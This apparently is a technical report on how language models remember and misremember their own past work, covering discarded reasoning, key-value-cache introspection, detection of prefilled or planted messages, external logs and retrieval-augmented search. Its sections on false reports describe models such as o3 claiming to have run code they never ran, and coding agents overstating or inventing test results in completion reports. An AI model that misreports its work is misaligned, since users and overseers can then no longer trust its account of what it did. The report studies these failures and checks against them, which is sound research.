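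The private notes are kept out of the public conversation, but they are still in the context window. On every turn the software pastes them back into the prompt, where the model reads them as ordinary text. If an update step garbled the secret word, the model would have nothing to compare it with. The notes also hide part of the system's state from its user, which has drawbacks.

For Hangman, then, keeping the reasoning instead of deleting it was nearly enough to solve the problem. Language models don't require the deletion, which is a choice made by the developers of the chat software. Baldelli and colleagues base their account of current practice on OpenAI and Hugging Face documentation they consulted in 2025, so it may not hold for every later product.

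### False reports that lost reasoning can't explain

In April 2025, before the Hangman experiment, the research organisation Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it hadn't run. Transluce suggested that discarded reasoning might be one cause. A model that must explain an earlier answer without access to the reasoning behind it is in much the same position as Gemini with its six blanks.

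But this can only explain false accounts of earlier turns. If a model falsely claims to have run code earlier in the same answer, its reasoning is still in the context. Halstead and Westover describe cases of this kind in o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. In one, the user asks for the result of a piece of code and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that, given difficult requests like this, the model sometimes falsely claims to have done the task, and that its reasoning trace frequently shows the deception is intentional. They suggest that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies, might produce this behaviour, and they list alternative hypotheses.

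Calling the deception intentional is an interpretation of the trace, which the model generated and which may not accurately describe what drove the answer. Still, if the trace shows that the model didn't do the work, better memory would not have prevented the false report. Training might prevent such reports, as might checking them against an action log before they reach the user.

The Hangman games probably involve both problems. Losing the word explains why Gemini couldn't answer correctly, but not why it answered at all instead of saying it no longer had a word. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to guess that Kalai and his coauthors describe. Keeping the reasoning removes the need for this particular bluff, but the model would still tend to guess when it lacks other information.

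### A record of intention in the cache

Signs of what a model was about to do could survive in the key-value cache as well as in the transcript and the reasoning trace. The cache holds the results of earlier computation, and some models seem to use those results when asked whether they meant to say something.

The main evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

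He then repeated the test with the same text but changed the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute). To make a vector for "bread", he took the activations at the point where the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this vector to the activations at the sentence, before the prefilled answer. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own.

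Lindsey did this for 50 pairs of sentences and words, with controls that rule out some simpler explanations. He injected unrelated words to test whether any injection would produce the effect, and he asked the model to copy out the sentence in case the injection had overwritten what it read. The effect didn't appear when he injected the matching word later, at the question about whether it was an accident. So the answer to "did you mean to say that?" depends in part on the model's internal state before the word, not just on the words in the transcript. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other Claude models showed some of it.

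When Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. The model stuck to a plausible reason in one example, but in the "bread" example the reason was so strained that the model backed away from it. The injection had created a false record that the model intended to say the word, but no record of why, and the model filled in the missing reason, much as Henry did with his adopted children.

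G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested the cache more directly. They used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, answered one of these and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. In one version of the test, it answered the open-ended prompt freely, wrote about a food other than haggis, and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. When the researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's message with those from the haggis prompt, the model reported that its answer was prefilled. They could produce this false alarm in all eight subject areas they tried, though the timing of the swap mattered.

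The reverse also worked. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open-ended prompt, the model usually judged the answer to be prefilled, giving that verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across five subject areas. Swapping in the matching cache entries pushed this below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, which suggests that the model compares its answer with the stored intention only when the comparison is needed.

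The "intention" held in the cache looks like an unusual kind of memory. It is what the model is inclined to say after a given text, so it comes back whenever the software recomputes the cache from that text. If a different model wrote the reply, the recomputed cache still holds this model's own inclination, and the mismatch between that inclination and the reply reveals that the reply was prefilled.

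For the same reason, the cache can't help the Hangman host. G. and Lindsey found that when a prompt leaves the topic open, post-trained models have largely settled on one before the first word of the answer. The cache for the opening message could therefore hold a leaning towards "planet", which would return at every turn. But if the host drew its word at random in a reasoning trace that has since been discarded, a cache computed from the public conversation contains no information about the draw. The theorem applies to this cache as it does to everything else that depends only on that conversation. The cache also contains no information about whether a test run passed, except what came from the text that reported the result.

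The evidence has other limits. Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm" across his experiments. G. and Lindsey tested prefill detection on one older model with short prompts, not on agents whose contexts are full of files and tool results. Lindsey is also an author of both papers, so the second isn't an independent replication.

In another experiment from the same study, which other groups have followed up, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, reports moderate detection rates, again with no false alarms, and traces the ability mostly to post-training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports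 that training can teach even a 7-billion-parameter model to name injected concepts, including one not used in that training.

The most relevant of these follow-ups, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), replicated the injected-thought test extensively in large open models and found that the models could detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying what it was. When asked to name the concept, they tended to give a common, concrete word such as "apple". A model can thus correctly report that it notices something unusual but invent its description of it, so a user who has confirmed the report has little reason to trust the description.

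### Do models notice when someone has altered their history?

The transcripts discussed so far were incomplete but genuine. But a developer may have written one of the turns attributed to the model. If the model treats that turn as its own, it will describe its past inaccurately even though it has read its context correctly.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice that text has been inserted into their own messages. They wrote 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model that disowns a violent message may only be reacting to the violence. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier turn.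 Finally, they asked the model whether any of its messages had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

In this test, Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never flagged a message that was its own. Better prompting helped a lot, and with the most effective method the model caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

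A model can also return to its own view without identifying the inserted text as foreign. With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference, or hedged away from the planted one, in 48.6% of cases, more often than it said that anyone had tampered. In 28% of cases with planted answer openings, it went along with the planted preference but still flagged the text as not its own. Across all the models tested, whether a model flagged the text was almost unrelated to whether it moved away from the planted preference (a correlation of 0.08). Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mostly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mostly affected whether the model moved away from it.

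Agent transcripts gave more erratic results. When the planted history showed an agent already misbehaving, Opus 4.5 disowned it 88% of the time, but the researchers had no genuine transcripts of such misbehavior by Opus 4.5, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Opus 4.5 could distinguish its own work from other models' quite well on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, but was close to chance on ordinary chat logs. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden tags that the test software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results substantially.

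In the SWE-bench tests, the models had the full transcript in context, with nothing deleted or summarised, but answers to "did you do this?" still depended on how the work had turned out and which model was answering. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a piece of work as theirs if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

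## What would make a memory independent of the context window?

A model can misdescribe its own work even with a complete transcript in its context. A record that another program keeps outside the context seems like a better source for what an agent did, but storing it there doesn't make the model's use of it independent of the context. The model normally decides what to look up by reading its context, and in many systems the result goes back into the context as text.

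Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store for relevant passages and places them in the context before the model answers. The passages are external memory while they are in the store, and part of the context once the software has pasted them in. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "dual identity" problem.

It helps to split the question up. The context can affect a memory at four points:

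- what goes into the store
- whether the model reads the store
- which entry it finds
- how much that entry counts in the output

This division is the report's own, though parts of it appear elsewhere. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading.

### A log that contradicts the context

Suppose a coding agent has been working for hours, and compaction has replaced the older part of its context with a summary that includes the false sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed". A separate program that the agent can't edit keeps a log with an entry for each version of the code. The entry for the current version is "tests: not run". The user asks whether the tests passed.

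Real agents rarely skip testing altogether. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents ran some tests on 99.7% of requests. A more common problem may be that the tests don't cover the final code. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' completion reports with recordings of their work. Among tasks that involved creating something new, it found six reports that contradicted the recordings. In four of them, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version had never run.

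Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real development work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, while 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check and 3.8% misreported an action, so the invented test run is a simple but atypical example.

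### How the false sentence can still determine the answer

The agent can't change the log, so its entry stays correct. But many memory systems also let the model write to the store, and it writes from its context. If the agent saves a progress note, the note will probably include "all tests passed", and the store will then hold both a correct entry and a false one. Another agent that takes over the next day may find either. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. The wrong total also went into a status file, which the agent corrected only after the user asked how six had become 14.

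A model that can choose when to read the log may not read it here, because its context already appears to contain the answer. Models can be good at recognising that they lack a fact. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for 90–92% of questions about news from after their training, but for only 2 of 200 questions within their existing knowledge. The study is preliminary, with one run per question, and its results may not apply when the context already contains a false answer.

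*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, has a less encouraging result. A model read a user's message and the three turns before it, then judged whether a reply would need memory. It flagged only 6 of the 40 messages that needed memory, and wrongly flagged 40 others. Developers can make this judgment unnecessary by having software read the log before every answer about test results.

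Even if the agent searches, it writes the query from its context. It might search for "results of the passing test run", which assumes that the run took place. *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. A follow-up question often makes no sense without the earlier turns, but rewriting it to include them can add a task or constraint that the user never mentioned. The paper's system therefore makes only the changes needed to interpret the question. The paper doesn't establish how often excessive rewriting occurs. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) provides 3,610 queries for testing retrieval when the query contains false premises, mistaken beliefs or irrelevant sentences.

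The search software may also fail to distinguish the log entry from the agent's false note, since both concern the same tests. Many systems use dense retrieval, which converts the query and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues built about 63,000 pairs of documents, each an original and a copy with one claim reversed. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, an older method that matches words, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two dense retrievers did so in 58% and 56%, close to chance.

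Both versions fitted the query topics, so preferring the original isn't necessarily correct. Still, the result suggests that reversing a claim has little consistent effect on a dense retriever's scores. The pairs were also imperfect, since one of two human raters judged that only 58% of the edited documents in a sample had stopped supporting the original claim.

A correct entry about the wrong thing can cause the same trouble. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version of the code.

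Finally, suppose the agent finds the right entry. In a typical retrieval system, the context now contains both "tests: not run" from the log and "they all passed" from the summary. The model computes its answer from both, and nothing in the attention formula ranks a log above a summary. Even the label on retrieved text can matter. *RealCompanion* compared two ways of choosing earlier messages to show the model, by search and by recency. On questions that needed memory, replies used the messages from one method more often than those from the other, by 14 points, but the order reversed when both sets had the same neutral label.

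*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) handles this step outside the context. Its software retrieves a stored fact and injects the answer only if a gate accepts it. Otherwise, the model predicts the answer on its own. A gate like this could still go wrong if the false sentence influenced its decision.

All four steps have to go right for the log to determine the answer:

$$P(\text{answer follows the log}) = p_{\text{write}} \cdot p_{\text{read}} \cdot p_{\text{find}} \cdot p_{\text{count}}$$

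Each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If each is 90%, the log determines the answer only about 66% of the time.

A model can miss many errors even when it has the record available. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each agent's report and a recording of the work that preceded it, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. Although it could read and search the recording, it caught only 59.71% of the unfaithful claims. A detector built with the same model and guided by a list of common errors caught 86.98%, with fewer false alarms. The experiment doesn't separate failures to find the evidence from failures to use it, but it shows that better instructions for checking can help a lot even with the same record.

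### Why complete independence would be useless

A memory that ignored the context completely would return the same thing whatever the user asked. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes a partial case of this in a working model. The memory is a table inside the network, and short runs of tokens determine which rows the model reads. Just before the first token of an answer, those tokens are always the same formatting, so the model read the same 16 rows there for all 1,986 questions in LoCoMo, a test of memory for long dialogues. Those rows held nothing from the dialogues. The model could still get information indirectly from rows it read earlier in the prompt, so the paper offers this only as a plausible explanation for the memory's poor results.

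A weaker property is more useful: the context may choose the question but not the answer. If $c$ is the context, $q(c)$ the query that the model forms from it, and $M$ the store, the value returned is

$$v = M[q(c)]$$

Two contexts that lead to the same query must then get the same value. In the example, the query might be "test status, current version", which would return "not run" whether or not the context contained the false sentence.

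*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) describes a simple mechanism of this kind. The model generates a marker and an index, and a separate operation, rather than the model, supplies the value stored at that index. However, the model can also write values to this memory, so an earlier context may have determined what it later reads. To serve as a check, the memory also needs contents from another source. The mechanism also doesn't ensure that the model performs the lookup or that its answer follows the result.

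Exact keys help, because a version number and the words "test status" leave little room for a false premise. They also make a memory less flexible. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies memories built into a model and finds that they work for facts requested in nearly the form in which they were written. These memories don't draw inferences from those facts. If a question needs two facts, other software has to retrieve one and use it to look up the other.

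To test for the weaker property, developers can keep the query fixed, change the rest of the context and check that the store returns the same value. They can then change the stored entry and see whether the model's final answer changes. If a system passes the first test but fails the second, its store is independent but doesn't affect the answer.

### Inherited constraint and live correction

The log is still needed even if developers train a model to be careful about claims that tests passed. In the philosophical paper *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) explains that such training can't make an output "answerable" to the facts. An output is answerable if a mismatch with the facts can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws.

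Some of this answerability is derivative, meaning that the model inherits it from training. People corrected many of the training texts against the facts, and the effects of those corrections can survive in the weights. Developers can strengthen this inherited answerability by training the model against test results, so that failed tests change its weights. But once training ends, new test results no longer change the weights. Answerability is live only if a new mismatch with the facts can still affect the output, which the log can make possible if the system reads it.

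Having a live route doesn't guarantee that a system can correct its errors. Reynolds lists five requirements:

- Relevant changes in the facts reach the system.
- The system can detect a mismatch.
- The check doesn't merely repeat the error it is supposed to catch.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- The system can act on it in time to improve the output.

Reynolds illustrates the last requirement with a thermometer connected to a monitor. The monitor compares the thermometer with a separate standard and raises a correct alert, but the people in charge ignore every alert. An agent fails in the same way if it retrieves "tests: not run" and then reports a pass. He calls a route "decorative" if it looks like access to evidence but supplies no relevant constraint, as when a search returns an outdated record.

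Reynolds proposes measuring a check's independence by how often the checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong, while also counting the correct outputs it wrongly rejects. The agent's progress note would do badly on this measure because the agent copied the false claim into it. The separate program's log should do much better, since its errors have different causes. Reynolds proposes experiments to test his framework but reports no results from real systems, so for now its value is in making these distinctions.

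### The main design choices

Proposals for external memory fall into four broad designs. Text retrieval pastes passages into the context. In pre-trained lookup, a model learns during pre-training to query a database instead of memorizing facts. Internal memory supplies stored information to the network's layers or output probabilities. In guaranteed copying, ordinary software inserts a value from a record, so the model doesn't generate it. The table gives typical choices, but individual systems vary.

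| Choice | Text retrieval | Pre-trained lookup | Internal memory | Guaranteed copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of entries | Passages of text | Tuples, such as name, attribute and value | Vectors or table rows | Fields in a record |
| Who writes | People, programs or the agent | Whoever builds the database | Training, or an update rule during use | A sensor, database or other program |
| What triggers a read | Every question, or the model's decision to search | A query that the model generates | Often every token | A placeholder or a fixed rule |
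| How the system addresses an entry | Similar meaning or shared words | Name and attribute | Similar vectors, or an address computed from tokens | Exact key |
| Where it enters | The context | The text that the model is generating | Layers or output probabilities | The final output |
| Can a person inspect it? | Yes | Yes | Usually not directly | Yes |

The internal designs vary the most. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) studies tables whose addresses follow mechanically from the input tokens, so the model doesn't separately decide what to look up. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes ExplicitLM, whose internal memory can be inspected because its entries are stored as readable text.

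Surveys divide this field in different ways. Zhoubian and colleagues sort memories by whether they have their own interface for storage or retrieval, when they change, and how long they last. Their survey leaves out RAG because it operates outside the model. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares memories over their whole life, from writing to deletion. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes another scheme, CoALA, which sorts memories by content into past events, facts, skills and whatever is in the context now.

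The key-value cache shows how much these categories depend on the survey's purpose. Zhang and colleagues class it as contextual memory, Han and colleagues as parametric memory, and Zhoubian and colleagues as implicit memory. None of those labels shows whether a memory can serve as a check. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a survey that comes closer, because it lists an agent's interactions with its environment, its internal reasoning and user feedback as separate sources of memory. This distinguishes a test result, which comes from the environment, from the false summary, which comes from the model.

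Han and colleagues also ask who decides what to store, and whether a system can prove what it remembered and remove it when needed. They rate stores outside the model's parameters highest for recording provenance (who or what wrote an entry, and from which source) and logging deletions, and memory in weights and caches lowest for audits and deletion. In the example, a person could open a text store, see that the agent wrote the "all tests passed" note, and delete it. Finding and removing the same claim would be much harder if an internal memory stored it as vectors.

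## What does looking facts up and pasting them into the context achieve?

Text retrieval adds text to a language model's prompt without changing the model. Chat assistants use it for web search and for remembering earlier conversations.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose a heating company wants a chatbot to answer engineers' questions from thousands of pages of boiler manuals. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the manuals into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, a neural network trained for search, then converts each passage into a vector. According to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), these vectors typically contain up to 4,096 numbers. Through training, the model tends to produce similar vectors for a question and the passages that answer it.

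When an engineer asks what pressure a certain boiler needs, the embedding model converts the question into a vector $u$ as well. The software scores each passage by multiplying its vector $v$ with $u$, number by number, and adding up the results:

$$\text{score} = u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d$$

Most systems scale all vectors to length 1, so the highest possible score is 1. If vectors had only two numbers, a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a question at (0.8, 0.6), and a passage at (1, 0) would score 0.80. The software pastes the text of the highest-scoring passages, say the top five, into the prompt with the question. The language model then generates an answer in the usual way.

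Web search in a chat assistant follows the same pattern, except that a search engine finds the pages and the model usually writes the query. In both cases the model can still ignore a correct passage. Splitting the documents into passages can also cause errors. If one passage gives a pressure and the next limits it to older boilers, the search may return only the first.

### How chat assistants remember earlier conversations

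Memory features also add text to the context, but products differ in what triggers this. In OpenAI's first version for ChatGPT, from February 2024, the model used a tool called "bio" to write a note when a user asked it to remember something, and the note appeared in the context of later conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind that automatically puts details from earlier conversations at the start of every new one. Simon Willison, a software developer, has followed these memory features on his blog since 2024.

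Claude worked differently when Willison examined it in September 2025. Each conversation started blank, and the model had one tool for searching past conversations and another for listing recent ones. Users could see every call, which Willison preferred because he likes to know what is in the context. That same week, Anthropic also announced a summary of past chats for business customers. This looks much more like OpenAI's approach, although users can read and edit the summary. Both companies had also introduced ways to confine memory to a single project.

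With automatic insertion, the model doesn't need to recognise when to look something up, but old text can influence answers it isn't relevant to. In May 2025 OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and wrote that user memory had worsened the problem in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

These memories mostly record what people said, which may be wrong, and they may leave out what the assistant said. Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineered both systems, found that ChatGPT's list of recent conversations included only the user's messages. Willison was relieved, because this made a model's mistakes in one chat less likely to carry over to the next. But such a list can't help ChatGPT answer a question about what it recommended last week. Claude's tools searched the original conversations, so they could find what Claude had said.

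A user who wants to know what an assistant has stored may have to ask the assistant. In March 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic's feature for importing memories into Claude was a prompt. The user pastes it into another assistant, which should list everything it has stored and confirm that the list is complete. That confirmation is also generated text, so the assistant could give it even if some entries were missing.

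### How much does search improve accuracy?

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; results updated August 2026) tested four models with their companies' own search tools. In one set, 783 questions covered facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Another 288 covered facts that had changed since training, such as who currently holds an office. The models could choose to search up to twice per question.

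Kale also built a simple alternative for the second set. Software ran a Google search for each question and took the titles and snippets of the top two results. The same language model summarised these and then answered from the summary. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, own search | Recent changes, own search | Recent changes, fixed Google search |
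|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Search made a large difference on the older facts, even though the models could in principle have known them. Haiku searched on 681 of the 783 questions. It had answered 438 of those incorrectly without search, and search corrected 295 of them. Search also turned 33 of the other 243 answers, which had been correct, into wrong ones.

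The figures for the other three models are less reliable, because they don't fully agree with Kale's own question-by-question counts. By those counts, for instance, GPT-5 got at most 47% of the older facts right without search, not 75.5%. Both sets of figures show a clear gain from search, but its size is uncertain.

On recent changes, the fixed search beat the models' own searches by 19 to 25 points. Kale warns that this compares two complete systems, which use different search engines. Still, the result counts against letting the model manage its own search, since the fixed search was very simple.

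When search raises accuracy, the new correct answers may replace false answers or only abstentions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* distinguishes the two because its multiple-choice questions included the option "not enough information". On 200 questions about news from after the models' training, GPT-5 mini without search answered 37% correctly and about 14% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With search, it answered 83% correctly and 3.5% incorrectly. Grok 4 Fast's wrong answers fell from about 6.5% to 1.5%. Search supplied many missing answers and removed around three quarters of the false ones. Faulty answer keys for some questions probably explain part of the remaining errors and abstentions.

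Search also made the models' stated confidence less informative. In Kale's tests on older facts, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 to 0.14 without search and 0.17 to 0.27 with it. The models became more accurate with search, but their confidence rose too far.

### Why a search can miss the right passage

Searches miss some relevant documents because the query is badly written or the embedding model is poor. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that searches that give each document a single vector also have a mathematical limit.

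A search returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores. From $n$ documents one can form $\binom{n}{k}$ different sets of $k$, and each might be the right answer to some question. For a search to return a particular set, there must be a question vector that scores every document in the set above every document outside it. Weller and colleagues require a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the two groups, since noise or rounding could reverse a smaller one. They prove that if every set is to be retrievable with vectors of $d$ numbers, then

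$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof limits how many question vectors can fit into a space. If two questions have different sets of correct documents, some document A belongs only to the first set and some document B only to the second. The first question must score A above B by $2\gamma$, and the second must score B above A by $2\gamma$. Nearly identical vectors can't produce such opposite rankings, and a short calculation shows that the two question vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap. They all lie inside a larger ball of radius $1 + \gamma$, so the number of questions is at most the larger ball's volume divided by the volume of a small one.

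With $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the vectors need at least this many numbers:

| Documents | $k=2$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

For a chatbot that pastes ten passages into the context, these minimum dimensions are far below those of modern vectors, and adding documents raises them slowly. This fits the main result of *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. The minimums become a problem for a search that must be able to return any set of hundreds or thousands of documents.

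Real requirements are higher than the bound. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the vectors directly, without deriving them from language, the vectors needed more than 18 numbers for 100 documents with $k=2$, where the formula gives 4. But the bound assumes that every possible set matters and that the search makes no mistakes. Weller and colleagues can't predict which sets a real system will fail to return.

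They also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short texts about what people like, and questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The leading single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 texts, the best of them placed less than 60% of the right answers in its top two results.

The bound doesn't explain these failures. Vectors with 12 numbers are enough for the 46-text version, and the models' vectors had at least 1,024. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that also found geometry wasn't the main difficulty in LIMIT. It reports the same pattern on more realistic tests, where single-vector search often performs far below what the document vectors would allow. The embedding models' vectors are large enough to represent the right answers, but the models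 haven't learned to find them.

Other search methods avoid the limit but have their own drawbacks. BM25, which matches words, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by nearly 90% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read all 46 texts at once. Reading every text in a large collection would be impractical, so developers use such models to reorder the results of a faster search.

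A third option is to give each text several vectors. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove that for some tasks single vectors must be exponentially large, while sets of vectors can stay a manageable size. In their experiments, multi-vector models improved much more with further training than single-vector models did.

### When the passages contain only part of the answer

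A search can also return a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

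Joren and colleagues used these labels to study models from 2024 on three sets of questions. Retrieval made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, since the retrieved text sometimes contains the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

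A model that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The leading models were still right on 35–62% of such questions, sometimes because they knew the missing fact and sometimes because they guessed. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share it got right by 2–10%. Training models on examples of "I don't know" was less successful, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

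Newer models may handle this better. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, GPT-5 mini searched and then abstained on 12% of the news questions, and searched and then answered wrongly on only 2.5%. However, it had an explicit option to abstain, which most people's questions don't include.

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, makes the stronger claim that one correct fact can be worse than none. He gave Claude Sonnet 160 questions that each require three linked facts, along with the retrieved passages and none, one, two or all three of the intermediate answers. He reports that confident wrong answers became more common with one fact, then declined as he added the others. He argues that the first fact gives the model something specific to build on, so it fills in the rest from its weights in a more confident tone.

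This is plausible, but Lathkar didn't measure how often answers were confidently wrong. He scored how confident each answer sounded, for example by counting hedging phrases and names, and calculated how well this score predicted whether a different retrieval method would have done better on the same question. The results were 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three, where 0.5 means no relation. He also didn't update the labels for whether another method would do better, even if an added fact led the model to the right answer.

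The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. By a standard formula, each value has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly the size of the rise. There was no rise for questions with two or four linked facts, although the paper's abstract describes a weaker one for four. There was also no rise when GPT-4o retrieved evidence step by step. Joren and colleagues' results are better evidence for the more modest conclusion that incomplete evidence can lead a model to answer when it should abstain.

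Lathkar suggests a simple remedy, which is to state in the prompt how many of the facts the model has and ask it to express uncertainty about the rest. He reports a drop of 0.118 in his measure, but this compares GPT-4o with the prompt to Claude Sonnet without it. GPT-4o scored 0.564 without the prompt, so the drop for GPT-4o alone was only 0.026.

### When the model doesn't search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, though it was right on 38 of the 39 where it did. It abstained on 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, missing the chance to use a tool that could probably have found the answer. Its instructions were to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, and different instructions might have changed the result.

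The wording of a question also affects whether models search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time when a question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 77–82% of the time when it didn't. Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% to 2% without such a cue. But many questions whose answers have changed contain no cue. A user who asks who runs a company may not know that it has a new chief executive, and the model's weights may still contain the old one's name.

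Kale's questions about recent changes contained cues such as "current", but the four models still skipped the search on 6 to 12.5% of them. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong. At the price Kale cites, $10 per thousand searches, always searching would cost about a cent per question. That seems worth paying when an outdated answer could do harm, even though searching occasionally turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

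### Checking facts while the answer is still in progress

Basic RAG searches once, before the model starts to answer, so a long answer may move on to claims that the retrieved passages don't cover. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Ewe, a system that pauses at intervals while generating an answer so that retrieval and fact-checking models can examine the text so far. Their feedback refreshes a working memory that the language model reads as it continues. This lets Ewe correct a false claim before later sentences build on it.

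In a 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested Ewe with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. Ewe raised VeriScore, a measure based on checking an answer's individual claims against evidence, by 2 to 6 points without making the answers less helpful. They acknowledge that the tests covered only English and that the human evaluation was small.

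The improvement is modest and depends heavily on the quality of the collection that Ewe searches. But Ewe consults its sources on a schedule, so unlike ordinary search tools, it doesn't depend on the model detecting a gap in its knowledge. Its working memory helps with the answer in progress, and the collection serves as the lasting record.

### How much text retrieval depends on the context

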